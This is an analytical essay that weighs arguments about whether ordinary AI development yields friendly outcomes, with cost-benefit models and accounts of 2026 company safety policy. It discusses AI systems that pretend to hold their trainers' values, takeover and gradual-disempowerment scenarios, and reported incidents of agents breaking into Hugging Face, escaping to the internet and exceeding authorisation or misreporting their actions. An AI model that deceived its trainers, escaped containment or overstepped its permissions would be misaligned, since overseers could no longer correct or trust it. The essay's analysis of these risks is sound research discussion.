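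Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, adds in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that companies may not want systems that pursue goals relentlessly. She contrasts a system that would do anything to keep a room at 68 degrees with one that just controls the heating and windows intelligently. The first might upgrade the house, buy research and eventually build a mining empire. If such systems cause harm whenever their owners specify a goal slightly wrongly, buyers will prefer milder ones, much as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways. She accepts that companies would still build systems more relentless than is good for society, because other people bear some of the harm.

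Grace also doubts that small errors in an AI's values would be disastrous. People disagree about values even after reflection, yet most would not call a future run according to someone else's values worthless. A future run by an AI whose values fell within the normal human range might be no worse than that. Yudkowsky had argued that value is fragile, because a future that lacked just one human value, such as the dislike of boredom, might repeat one pleasant moment forever. Grace answers that people leave out whole values when they write a list from memory, whereas image models trained on thousands of photographs almost never leave the nose off a face.

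Her answer is persuasive for systems that learn human values imperfectly and then act on them. She allows for one exception, a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the values its trainers want. Its real goal could be almost anything, even if the training data is good. Much of the disagreement about d is therefore over how often training produces such systems, which we can't determine from good behavior in ordinary use.

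In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argue that existing work already answers Grace's points, or that a slightly different version of the argument for AI risk avoids them. They think current alignment techniques are probably not enough to prevent a catastrophe. But they do not discuss how likely solutions are to appear without work by people motivated by the long-term future, which anyone estimating d needs to know.

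### The production web

Suppose that the optimists are right and each system does roughly what its owner asks. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that humanity could still die out. The main example in his *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) is a story about a "production web" of automated companies:

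1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language skills with planning. Competing companies turn it into software that recommends business decisions, and managers discover that it can run their staff directly.
2. Companies that don't automate fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers, sometimes including chief executives.
3. The most automated firms, in materials, property, construction and utilities, begin to trade mainly with one another and with new robotic manufacturers. One firm develops software that can do engineering, including improvements to the management software. Within a few years most of these firms have replaced all their workers, who receive generous retirement packages.
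4. People enjoy a flood of cheap goods. The firms find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so regulators lose the records they used to audit. Board members can't tell whether their own companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. Lawyers can't show that consumers have suffered, because prices are so low.
5. Everyone eventually realises that the firms' objectives are incompatible with human survival. By then people depend on the firms for basic needs, and the factories are too well defended to shut down. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen run out, and humanity dies.

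Critch then changes the details, but the ending is always the same. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports. Firms move to countries with looser rules, which boom, while stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that reaches the same result whoever carries out each step. For example, when a group walks to a restaurant, different people may take the lead, and someone who wanders off usually rejoins the others.

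In the production web, competition sustains the process by eliminating slower ways of producing things, eventually including those that rely on people. Aligning or shutting down a single company would not stop the process, because a rival would take that company's place. Critch recommended giving AI systems a strong preference against marginalising people and reducing competitive pressure to a tolerable level.

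Paul Christiano objected in the comments that the story contains no explanation of why a firm would stop serving its shareholders. He argued that a firm whose AI was aligned with its shareholders would automate, trade with other automated firms and produce as efficiently as possible. It would then spend the proceeds on what the shareholders wanted, including breathable air. If oxygen ran short, the firm would work as hard to secure it as other firms worked to secure electricity. An aligned chief executive would also warn the board about the danger.

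Christiano agreed that competition forces firms to produce and invest, but he thought the cost of looking after people would be too small to matter. He compared an economy that saves 99 percent of its income with an owner who saves only 95 percent. By the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, he said, that owner's share would have fallen by about half. If wealth simply grows in proportion to the savings rate, the owner does even better:

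10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69

The owner spends five times as large a fraction of income as everyone else and still keeps about 69 percent of the original share, in a far richer world.

Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. In his story, the automated chief executive at first meets regularly with the board, which keeps its decisions closer to what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to act without them. It warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less well, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement. Critch pointed out that small errors compound, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. Regular meetings would keep correcting those errors, so the argument depends on boards giving up control and never taking it back.

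Carl Shulman, who also took part in the discussion, thought governments would step in. The United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China produced over 40 percent of the world's output, and they already regulated companies for reasons much less serious than extinction. If their AI advisers were honest enough to warn them that they were about to die, a handful of governments would have the motive and the power to force a slowdown. He believed that aligning each AI system reasonably well with its user would remove most of the risk.

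One participant answered with a scenario in which leaders overestimate their AI systems' skill in strategy. The systems sincerely recommend automatic retaliation, which starts a war that nobody can stop. Shulman found it hard to believe that leaders would irreversibly hand over such decisions to systems too incompetent to foresee the result. The other participant was less sure, because leaders might assume that systems better than people at most things were better at this too.

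Critch estimated at least a 10 percent chance this century of an extinction caused by two or more cultures gradually giving up control of their technology, against about 3 percent for a takeover by a single AI system. But he had trouble explaining why the most ruthless firms would win. He suggested that the production departments of rival countries would cooperate better with each other than the countries themselves could. Christiano asked why an American widget maker would share its methods with a Chinese competitor for free when selling them would pay better, and Critch gave no convincing example.

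On balance, Christiano's argument about perfectly aligned firms was more convincing than Critch's. His objection is weaker for firms whose AI is slightly misaligned but good enough to keep using, and commercial testing seems likely to produce such firms. Rohin Shah, who summarised Critch's post for his newsletter, thought its story required failures of both alignment and coordination, and that greatly reducing either would make it implausible. The production web is therefore less of a separate danger than the post's title suggests. Competition matters chiefly because it gives companies reasons to tolerate imperfect systems and to stop supervising them.

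### Gradual disempowerment

Critch's story is mostly about companies, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, applies similar reasoning to governments and culture. The paper, which also appeared as a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that institutions serve people partly because they need people's help. Companies need workers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to create and pass on ideas. If AI can do all of this better and more cheaply, institutions have less reason to take care of people.

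A state funded by taxes on AI profits, for example, has little incentive to represent its citizens. It may also use AI to influence what they read and believe, which makes it harder for them to organise. They then lose more political power, and with it the ability to protect their income. None of this requires an AI to rebel, so Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not be enough. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this process.

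The best critique is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum. It agrees that states may neglect citizens whose labour they no longer need, and that a small number of owners, executives and officials could end up with most of the power. But it finds little argument that those people would lose power too, unless their AI systems were misaligned. A president with loyal and extremely capable AI advisers seems better able to stay in charge than presidents are today.

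The post also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. People can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and an aligned AI might be better in each respect, so refusing to hand anything over could be a serious mistake. Other sceptics expect the people who control organisations to insist on honest advice. If things were going badly, those people could vote to change course.

A defender of the theory imagined that a ruler's or citizen's AI might admit that people were losing control and that only massive government reform would help. It would then decline to explain how to bring the reform about, because government overseers supervise it and the plan might be illegal. This is a fair point about ordinary citizens, but it is weaker for people in power, who would write the rules for their own advisers.

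The critique therefore weakens the claim that all of humanity will lose control, but it has less effect on d. A future in which a few thousand people own everything and everyone else lives at their discretion would probably not count as friendly, however obedient the machines were, though how bad it would be is a separate question.

In *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences criticises gradual scenarios on sociological grounds. He notes that in these scenarios every feedback makes matters worse and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He considers this implausible because people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. Borrowing an image from a history of military technology, he says that an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

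Resistance might be disorderly or fail. Jedlička compares expectations about AI to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail. Fear of advanced AI could likewise cause major social conflict before the AI exists. He calls this kind of break a "social singularity."

His argument matters for the calculation because people may change the course of AI through strikes, elections and lawsuits even if nobody new joins trajectory work. Anyone who leaves this resistance out of the default will credit campaigners with changes that would have happened without them, and will also set d too low if the resistance does more good than harm.

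### Corporations as a precedent

Corporations offer some historical evidence on whether powerful, imperfectly aligned systems destroy their makers. Grace takes the usual argument for AI catastrophe and replaces "AI system" with "corporation". Corporations pursue goals, nobody knows how to give them exactly the right ones, and maximising revenue is useful for a while but harmful if pursued without limit. They are also far more capable than any individual and tend to accumulate power. The argument therefore seems to imply that corporations will end humanity. They do cause real problems, but other organisations have kept those problems roughly under control, and many people are glad that corporations exist.

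Grace expected the reply that corporations consist of people, and perhaps are not clever or coherent enough to be so dangerous. She answered that the argument about AI must then include those conditions and show that AI lacks the same limits. That is reasonable, and for some of the limits it isn't hard to do. A corporation can do only what it persuades its employees to do, and they can refuse an order or report it to the police. Its directors breathe the same air as everyone else, and its plans can't go beyond what human minds can devise. A company that replaces its staff with AI, as in the third step of Critch's story, removes most of these limits at once. The record of corporations is therefore good evidence about a period when AI assists human employees, but weak evidence about a period when AI has replaced them.

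*Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to Grace on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to the choice of example. The US and Chinese governments are much larger and more powerful than any company, and the most powerful organisations should pose the largest risks, just as the most powerful AI systems should. Governments also built nuclear weapons. Humanity has survived them so far, but has come close enough to nuclear war that few people would find the precedent reassuring.

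AI systems, like corporations, might find that breaking the law isn't worthwhile. Grace observes that taking over the world would help with nearly any goal, but is so difficult that hardly anyone considers it. An AI told to maximise Amazon's market share might just sell people a huge number of products instead. Critics answer that a sufficiently capable system would eventually find a takeover easy. One commenter pointed out that this argument compares future AI with the defences of 2022. People will learn to control AI better in the meantime and may use some systems to guard against others, so the level of ability that a takeover requires will keep rising, though nobody knows whether it will rise faster than the ability of AI systems.

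### What this implies for d

Ordinary development produces friendly AI only if the decisive systems do what their owners want, closely enough for safety, and the owners' use of them leads to a future people would endorse. Call the probability of obedient systems x, and the probability of a good result from obedient systems y. Then:

d = x·y

Someone who trusts customers, checking and Grace's argument about small errors might set x at 0.9. If they also agree with Christiano and Shulman about competition, they might set y at 0.9, which makes d 0.81. Someone who expects training to produce pretenders and power to become concentrated might set x at 0.2 and y at 0.5, which makes d 0.1. These values are illustrations, but an informed person could hold either position. If x and y are both 0.6, d is 0.36, close to the 0.3 in the worked example.

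The evidence rules out little between those extremes. The GPT-4o episode raises x somewhat, because the company noticed a fault and removed it within days. The Hugging Face incident lowers x, because safeguards failed in a test that the developer was running. Neither shows how many faults remain hidden. There is hardly any direct evidence for y, since nobody has seen an economy run mainly by obedient machines. An estimate of d below 0.05 would need a strong argument that pretenders are common or that competition is nearly irresistible. An estimate above 0.9 would need equally strong evidence that pretenders are rare and that owners will use their power well.

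Changing d alone does not alter the ranking of research, adoption work and mitigation, but changing the reason for failure does. The worked example assumed that a workable method rescues any future in which companies use it. With x and y both at 0.6, ordinary development fails in 64 futures out of 100. In 40 of those the systems disobey, and in the other 24 they obey but the result is still bad. A method that only makes systems obey their owners can help only in the 40, and the result would be good in 60 percent of those, so it can rescue at most 24 of the 64.

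If companies would use the method half the time and the value gap is 90, one percentage point on s then adds:

(1 − x)·y·a·Δs·(V_F − V_D) = 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 90 = 0.108

The original formula would give 0.288. Adoption work loses value in the same proportion, while mitigation loses none. Raising y by one percentage point, perhaps through an agreement that eases competition or a law that spreads AI profits more widely, would add 0.576 if s is 0.2. The gain is this large because a higher y improves every future in which systems obey. It is more than five times the gain from raising s by one point, though it may also be more than five times as hard to achieve.

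## How much better a friendly outcome is than the default

Unfriendly futures can differ greatly. If AI systems pursue goals nobody chose, there may be no people left, but if they obey a few thousand owners, billions of others may live comfortably but hold no power. Forecasts alone can't determine the gap between V_D, the average value of such futures, and V_F. Two people who expect the same future may score it at −50 and 80 because they disagree about whose lives count and what makes a civilisation worth having.

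### Counting only people alive today

Many people doubt that creating happy people does any good, and care only about those who already exist. On a strict version of this view, extinction is bad because it would cut short about eight billion lives, and the loss of later generations doesn't matter.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) found that even this view can justify very large spending. American agencies that write safety rules value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3 percent.

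Jones then accounts for how much spending would reduce the risk. In his main case, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in about ten years' time, and no amount of spending can remove more than half of that risk. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent.

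Because the inputs are so uncertain, he ran the model ten million times with different values, including risks from 0 to 2 percent. In 65 percent of the runs, the best policy was to spend at least 1 percent of GDP, and the average optimal spending was 8.1 percent of GDP. One percent of American GDP is about $270 billion, more than 2,000 times the philanthropic funding for AI safety in 2024.

In 33 percent of the runs, however, the best policy was to spend nothing. Spending is worthwhile, roughly, only when:

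(share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove) × (years until the danger) × (value of removing that risk, in years of GDP) > 1

In the main case this is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If spending were a fifth as effective, the result would be 0.6 and the best budget would be zero, although the danger would be just as great. The model has a single budget for reducing risk, so a government can't use it to choose between paying theorists and paying inspectors.

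In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) asked how much extinction risk an imaginary planner, acting for everyone, would accept in exchange for AI that raises economic growth to 30 percent a year. The answer depends on how quickly the benefits of extra consumption shrink. The planner accepts a 45 percent chance of immediate extinction if every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, but only about a 1 in 100,000 chance if wellbeing levels off towards a ceiling, which Growiec and Prettner consider more realistic.

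The second figure seems less reliable than the first. The published results imply that the model sets today's consumption at about 47,000 times the level at which life has no value. In the model, people are therefore already so close to the ceiling that AI can add almost nothing to their well-being. If today's consumption were only 50 times that level, the same equations would give a tolerable risk of about 1 percent.

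Growiec and Prettner also calculated that, under the assumption that makes people more willing to gamble, the planner would give up as much as 87.5 percent of all consumption, every year, forever, to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety and alignment research. But their estimate is the value of removing the risk by any means, so a treaty that removed it would be worth as much as technical research that did.

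A donor also needs to compare AI with other causes. In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, Lewis (2018) assumed a 1 percent chance of extinction this century, which spending $1 billion a year would cut to 0.99 percent. Counting only the years that people now alive would lose, he estimated an average cost of $9,200 per year of life saved. That is worse than the best global health charities but better than much healthcare spending in rich countries. A commenter on his post assumed a 10 percent risk from AI within 50 years, which a one-time $1 billion would cut to 9.9 percent. On those assumptions, saving a life costs $125, compared with the $3,000 to $7,000 the commenter quoted for a charity that distributes malaria nets.

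So the case for spending on AI does not depend on trillions of future people, and it can avoid most of the worries about Pascal's mugging. But counting only living people does affect which work looks best, because many of them would die during a delay. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75 percent of everyone alive. If friendly AI would prevent all those deaths, a pause would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points per year to break even on the number of deaths. The threshold is actually lower because many of those who die are old and no AI could save all of them. Still, counting only living people favours research that produces results quickly, and mitigation that keeps people alive under unfriendly AI, over a long pause.

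### Counting future generations

Humanity might last for millions of years and settle other planets, so extinction could prevent trillions of lives. Even modest concern for these people greatly increases spending in Jones's model. Adding one future generation as large as the present population raised the average across his runs from 8.1 to 18.4 percent of GDP.

The longer the future, the more permanent effects matter relative to temporary ones, but this doesn't in itself favour research over trajectory work. A rule that limits what AI systems may control, and lasts a million years, keeps its share of the total value, while a programme that supports displaced workers for 30 years adds almost nothing by comparison. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016) argues that most good works fade as laws and societies change, but a superintelligent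 AI would protect its own goals, perhaps for billions of years, so whoever influences those goals has an unusually lasting effect. The Center works mainly on preventing future suffering.

The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the size of this vast future. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he starts with a simple model in which each century is worth v and humanity faces the same risk r of extinction in every one. The expected value of the future is then:

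v·(1 − r)/r

If the risk r is 20 percent in every century, the expected future is worth only four centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f adds f·v, where v is the value of one century, however large r is. Lowering the risk from 20 to 18 percent cuts it by a tenth, so it is worth a tenth of a century. Someone who expected 10,000 safe centuries after this one would value the same cut at 200 centuries, or 2,000 times as much. A high estimate of risk therefore weakens the argument that reducing risk is valuable because the future could be vast, unless the danger will soon pass.

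In *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, Thorstad adds that many calculations quote the risk over the whole future instead of the risk in each century, which makes an extraordinary reduction in risk look small. For humanity to have even a one-in-a-million chance of lasting a billion years, the risk in each century must average only about 1.4 in a million. Many calculations also leave out the other dangers that people would still face after escaping one, and they assume that future populations will grow to fill the available space, although birth rates have been falling in much of the world.

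People who expect a vast future usually reply that this is a uniquely dangerous period and that the risk will drop once it ends. The reply is more plausible for AI than for most dangers. Brian Tomasik, who cares mainly about reducing suffering, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* that a single AI in control of everything would be very unlikely to go extinct because it would think through risky actions before taking them. Growiec and Prettner suggest that advanced AI could design vaccines or enforce nuclear disarmament, but it could just as well design pathogens. A lasting drop in risk therefore depends on who or what is in control, which nobody can predict with much confidence.

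Thorstad gives a good reason not to multiply every small probability by trillions of lives. A persistent risk shortens friendly and unfriendly futures alike, so his argument matters less for choosing between research and lasting mitigation than for valuing temporary benefits. If the expected future is four centuries long instead of 10,000 centuries, supporting displaced workers for 30 years is no longer negligible.

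### Whether an unfriendly future is worth nothing

*When is unaligned AI morally valuable?*, a 2018 essay by Paul Christiano, considers whether a future controlled by unaligned AI could still have value. AI systems that didn't share human preferences might flourish on their own terms, and people might have good reason to be glad that they did. Christiano asks which systems would be good successors, meaning ones it would be reasonable to hand the universe to. He tentatively guessed that the possibility of unaligned AI being a good successor recovers about a quarter of the value that people would lose by building it, although he thought more reflection could change the figure to zero or to more than 90 percent.

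Christiano did not think people should welcome whatever AI they happen to create. He thought comparing AI to a company was just as accurate as the common comparison to humanity's children. An automated PepsiCo might spread through the universe maximising its equivalent of profit, and it is not obvious that this would be good.

One reader objected that if people are happy to hand the future to an AI, it is already more or less friendly, whatever its origins. That is partly right. A successor whose effects people would endorse on reflection counts as friendly in this calculation, so the chance of creating one by accident belongs in d. Only successors that people would regret but still value somewhat belong in V_D. Adding Christiano's quarter to V_D and also raising d for the same reason would count it twice.

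*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people expect so little from unaligned AI because they imagine a machine that turns everything into paperclips. According to the post, real systems might be conscious, perhaps more so than people, and might care about the welfare of others at least as much as most humans do. It concludes that the value of alignment work is very uncertain and may be close to zero under total utilitarianism, which adds up all wellbeing regardless of whose it is. The post considers the benefits much clearer for people alive today, because aligned AI would probably preserve humanity and improve their lives.

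A commenter disagreed with much of this, but granted that none of the objections made a clear and strong case that unaligned AI would be worth less. The commenter expected that most future minds would not be workers who exist for economic reasons, so the kind of AI that the economy selects for may be a poor guide to how good the future would be. That depends more on what those in control choose to create once they are rich. Humans who reflected carefully might choose more altruistic projects than an AI would, but there is hardly any evidence either way. Setting V_D at either zero or 80 therefore requires an argument.

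Other civilisations could also affect V_D. According to the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis, little is lost if humanity never spreads through space, because alien civilisations would use most of the same resources about as well. One defence of it relies on estimates that aliens would recover 84 percent of the resources and create at least 90 percent as much value with them as humanity would. Together, these estimates imply that aliens would produce at least about 75 percent of the expected value of humanity's expansion, so extinction would lose at most about a quarter of it.

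On this hypothesis, an AI that wiped out humanity and then stopped working would do much less harm than one that went on to spread, because the second would take resources that another civilisation might have used well. In a rough model that gives friendly AI even odds, the most valuable option is improving the odds that any AI which does spread is friendly. Accepting the hypothesis raises the value of preventing the spread of an unfriendly AI from zero to 56 percent of that option's value, and lowers the value of preventing extinction by nuclear war or engineered disease from 56 percent to 14 percent.

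These estimates deserve little weight. Nobody has observed another civilisation, and the 90 percent figure comes largely from having no evidence that aliens would be better or worse than humans. The 84 percent figure also depends on the assumption that people should treat their own choices as deciding what their exact copies elsewhere in the universe choose. The hypothesis still shows that V_D depends on what an unfriendly AI does after it takes control, and mitigation might influence that.

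### How good a friendly future would be

V_F is also uncertain, because a future that people are glad to live in may contain only a small part of the value that was possible. In *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, argues that making good futures better may be as high a priority as avoiding futures with almost no value. His argument underlies the S × F model described earlier.

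A surviving civilisation may fall short because a very good future may require several independent things to go well, such as the treatment of digital minds and the division of resources in space. If there are five such factors, each reaches 60 percent of its best level, and they multiply, the future achieves only 8 percent of what was possible. If their contributions add instead, it achieves 60 percent. Much of the disagreement is therefore over whether one serious moral mistake can ruin an otherwise excellent civilisation. Factory farming makes this easier to believe, because it shows that a rich and free society can still cause suffering on a vast scale. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* describes the central argument as surprisingly robust but criticises the series for often speculating too much about how the future would go.

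If MacAskill is right, the value gap may be far smaller than 90. Suppose that 100 stands for the best feasible future, that a typical friendly future scores 20, and that V_D is still 10. The same unit of research then gains 0.035 instead of 0.315, so mitigation that raises V_D by 0.5 would gain nine times as much. Another option is to improve the friendly futures themselves. If this work raises V_F by ΔV_F, the gain is:

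p·ΔV_F

With p at 0.37, raising V_F by 0.1 would slightly outperform the research, and raising it by about 0.85 would match the mitigation. The full *Better Futures* series discusses legal rights for AI systems, rules for settling space, and better ways for societies to make decisions together. Most of this is trajectory work, and it could help even if technical safety turned out to be easy. Such work is probably less tractable, so someone who shares MacAskill's ethics could still choose safety research, though probably not on the grounds that a friendly outcome would be close to ideal.

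### When preventing suffering comes first

For people who think preventing extreme suffering matters much more than creating happiness, an empty universe is far from the worst outcome. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that if an AI with badly chosen values spreads through space, the best anyone could hope for is a universe where everyone is dead and the AI's machines feel nothing. The AI might instead create vast numbers of conscious workers, or simulate the evolution of life on many planets and repeat millions of years of animal suffering each time.

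A friendly AI could cause suffering too. Tomasik compared a human-controlled AI with a rogue one, using numbers he described as made up. His entries for the rogue AI total −210 in arbitrary units, including −80 for painful experiments and −100 for the chance that it finds a way to make the universe larger or longer-lasting. His entries for the human-controlled AI total about −228. Human empathy would make the experiments less cruel, but people might run enormous numbers of simulations for their own sake, such as violent games with conscious characters, and sadists might get access to the computers. Tomasik added 50 points for ways to reduce suffering that nobody has thought of yet.

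On these numbers the value gap is −18, so research that makes friendly AI more likely does slight harm. But the gap is much smaller than several of the guesses behind it, and Tomasik warned that other considerations might outweigh everything on his list. Removing the 50 points would make human control look much worse than rogue AI, and doubling them would make it look better. The comparison is a reason to doubt that a suffering-focused person should automatically support safety research, but a poor reason to oppose it.

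A stronger reason for concern is that research might only partly succeed. An AI that almost shares human values might create trillions of simulated people to give them good lives, but simulate them badly to save computing power, so that many go mad or suffer constantly. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips would have no reason to fill the universe with human-like minds. The Center on Long-Term Risk raises the same worry about getting an AI's values "half-right". If people kept control of the AI, they could notice the mistake and fix it. Tomasik therefore thinks the danger may be greatest if safety research is good enough to give an AI roughly human values but not to keep it under human control.

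In the worked example, one unit of research adds 3.5 friendly futures in every 1,000. Suppose a near miss scores −500 and an ordinary failure scores 10. The research then does net harm if it also turns more than about 0.6 ordinary failures in 1,000 into near misses, or roughly one for every six friendly futures it adds. If a near miss scores only −100, the limit is nearly 2.9 in 1,000, or about four for every five. Someone who thinks near misses would be horrific could therefore conclude that the research does net harm, even if near misses are uncommon. The worry is much less serious for someone who thinks a flawed attempt at human values would usually be better than paperclips, as Grace's argument about small errors implies.

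Nobody knows how often research would produce near misses. Methods that let people correct or shut down a system lower the risk, while methods that only give it more human-like goals might increase it. Tomasik also suggests choosing designs that would do less damage if control failed. For example, an uncontrolled AI with the goal of minimizing something, such as cancer, would be far better than one with the goal of maximizing something. Choosing such designs counts as mitigation in the calculation, even when engineers do it.

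### The worked example with a different default

The table recalculates the three gains for different values of V_D, keeping everything else as in the worked example. Its rows could represent the views that an unfriendly future would contain much more suffering than happiness, that it would be nearly empty, and that unaligned AI would build a civilisation almost as good as a human one.

| V_D | Research (s + 0.01) | Adoption work (a + 0.02) | Mitigation (V_D + 0.5) | Ranking |
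|---|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 0.525 | 0.420 | 0.315 | Research, adoption, mitigation |
| 10 | 0.315 | 0.252 | 0.315 | Research and mitigation tie, then adoption |
| 80 | 0.070 | 0.056 | 0.315 | Mitigation, research, adoption |

Research gains 25% more than adoption work in every row, while mitigation moves from the smallest gain to the largest as V_D rises. When V_D is 80, mitigation gains 4.5 times as much as research. Adoption work gains more than mitigation only when V_D is below −12.5.

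The changes in ranking depend on the assumption that mitigation always adds 0.5 points. It may be easier to improve a terrible future than one already nearly as good as a friendly one. If mitigation instead closes a fixed share of the gap, and adds 0.5 points when the gap is 90, it ties with research in every row. Expecting a terrible default is therefore a reason to choose research only if mitigation can't reduce the worst harms by the same share as milder ones.

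Someone who can't choose between the three values of V_D could give each a third of their confidence. The average is then about 13, which puts research at 0.303, just behind mitigation at 0.315. But this treats a point on one moral view as equal to a point on another, and philosophers have no agreed way to convert between them. A view on which extreme suffering is a thousand times worse than most people think could dominate the average even if someone gave it only 1 percent of their confidence.

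## What work on the corporate course of AI can change

Rules can raise *a*, the chance that companies adopt a safety method. Delays can raise *s*, and limits on AI systems can raise *V_D*. Companies and governments tried all three kinds of measure in 2026, often within weeks of a serious incident, which makes it hard to tell how much campaigners contributed to the results.

### Company policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, consisted of if-then commitments. If a model passed a set level of ability, for instance in helping to make biological weapons, the company would have to add stricter safeguards. If it couldn't add them in time, it would pause development and deployment, regardless of what its rivals did.

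Anthropic dropped the promise on 24 February 2026. When it announced the new version, Anthropic (2026) said the old one had worked in some respects. To meet its own standard, the company had built better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons and had switched on the stricter safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the original policy. California, New York and the European Union (EU) later began requiring companies to publish such frameworks. If that account is right, one company's practice spread to two rivals and then into law, which is what adoption work tries to achieve. But Anthropic is describing its own influence, and legislators might have written similar rules without it.

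The part of the policy meant to slow Anthropic down did worse. The company found that tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies finished. Anthropic had also hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade governments to act, but mostly they didn't. No company could put some of the later safeguards in place alone. RAND, an American research organisation, judged that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

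The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, some demanding security measures became industry recommendations, but the company did not lower any safeguard already in place. Semafor reported that an executive explained the change by saying unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI policy closely, wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many informed outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything.

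That conclusion goes too far. In the rewrite, Anthropic kept the safeguards it could maintain while staying competitive and dropped the promise that might have made it fall behind. Company policy therefore looks like a reasonable way to raise *a* for methods that burden companies little, but a poor way to gain time.

Anthropic has replaced some hard commitments with public goals, and it grades its own progress towards them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists one goal that the company completed on 6 October, almost three months early. The goal was to find ways around its weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them, and the company built an automated system to do so. This is useful work, but a company that chooses its own goals and grades itself can avoid goals that would hurt it. The new policy does require outside experts to review the company's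 risk reports in certain circumstances.

### Pressure from staff

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means of slowing automated AI development. The letter had 1,134 signatures at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and more than 1,200 a day later (Fortune, 2026).

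Companies compete hard for these employees, which gives the employees some power over them. But the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, so the letter was only partly a case of staff pressing management. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a statement in which OpenAI endorsed the aim. OpenAI said that progress might "at some point in the future" become so fast that the world would need to slow it, but did not commit to any immediate action.

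The letter could raise s if it led to tools that make a later slowdown possible. Its effect is hard to isolate because OpenAI had admitted a week earlier that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes why good intentions may not be enough. Every company might prefer that all of them slow down, but each does best if it carries on while the others stop. The letter shows that people at several companies want to cooperate, but it doesn't remove the incentive to carry on.

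Individual recruits can also apply pressure. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was a reason. "Almost without fail", he says, other companies take much more interest in the practice once a few candidates have done this. For someone with two job offers, this takes one email. The only evidence that it works is Amodei's word, and he has a reason to think well of his company's influence. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) raises the further concern that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may overstate how much the practice mattered to them.

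### Pauses and a shelved release

Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the July break-in had forced the company to pause its own training. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Press Trust of India dated the incident to 20 September, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, so the second pause lasted at most 11 days. OpenAI barred internet access during training, had teams of agents try to break out of their own restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found.

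In late September OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most advanced model. The company said the model wasn't good enough at staying within what users had authorised or at reporting what it had done. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The episode fits Steinhardt's prediction about pressure from customers, who have reason to dislike an agent that exceeds its instructions. It may not have given researchers much more time, because a company can keep using an unreleased model to develop the next one.

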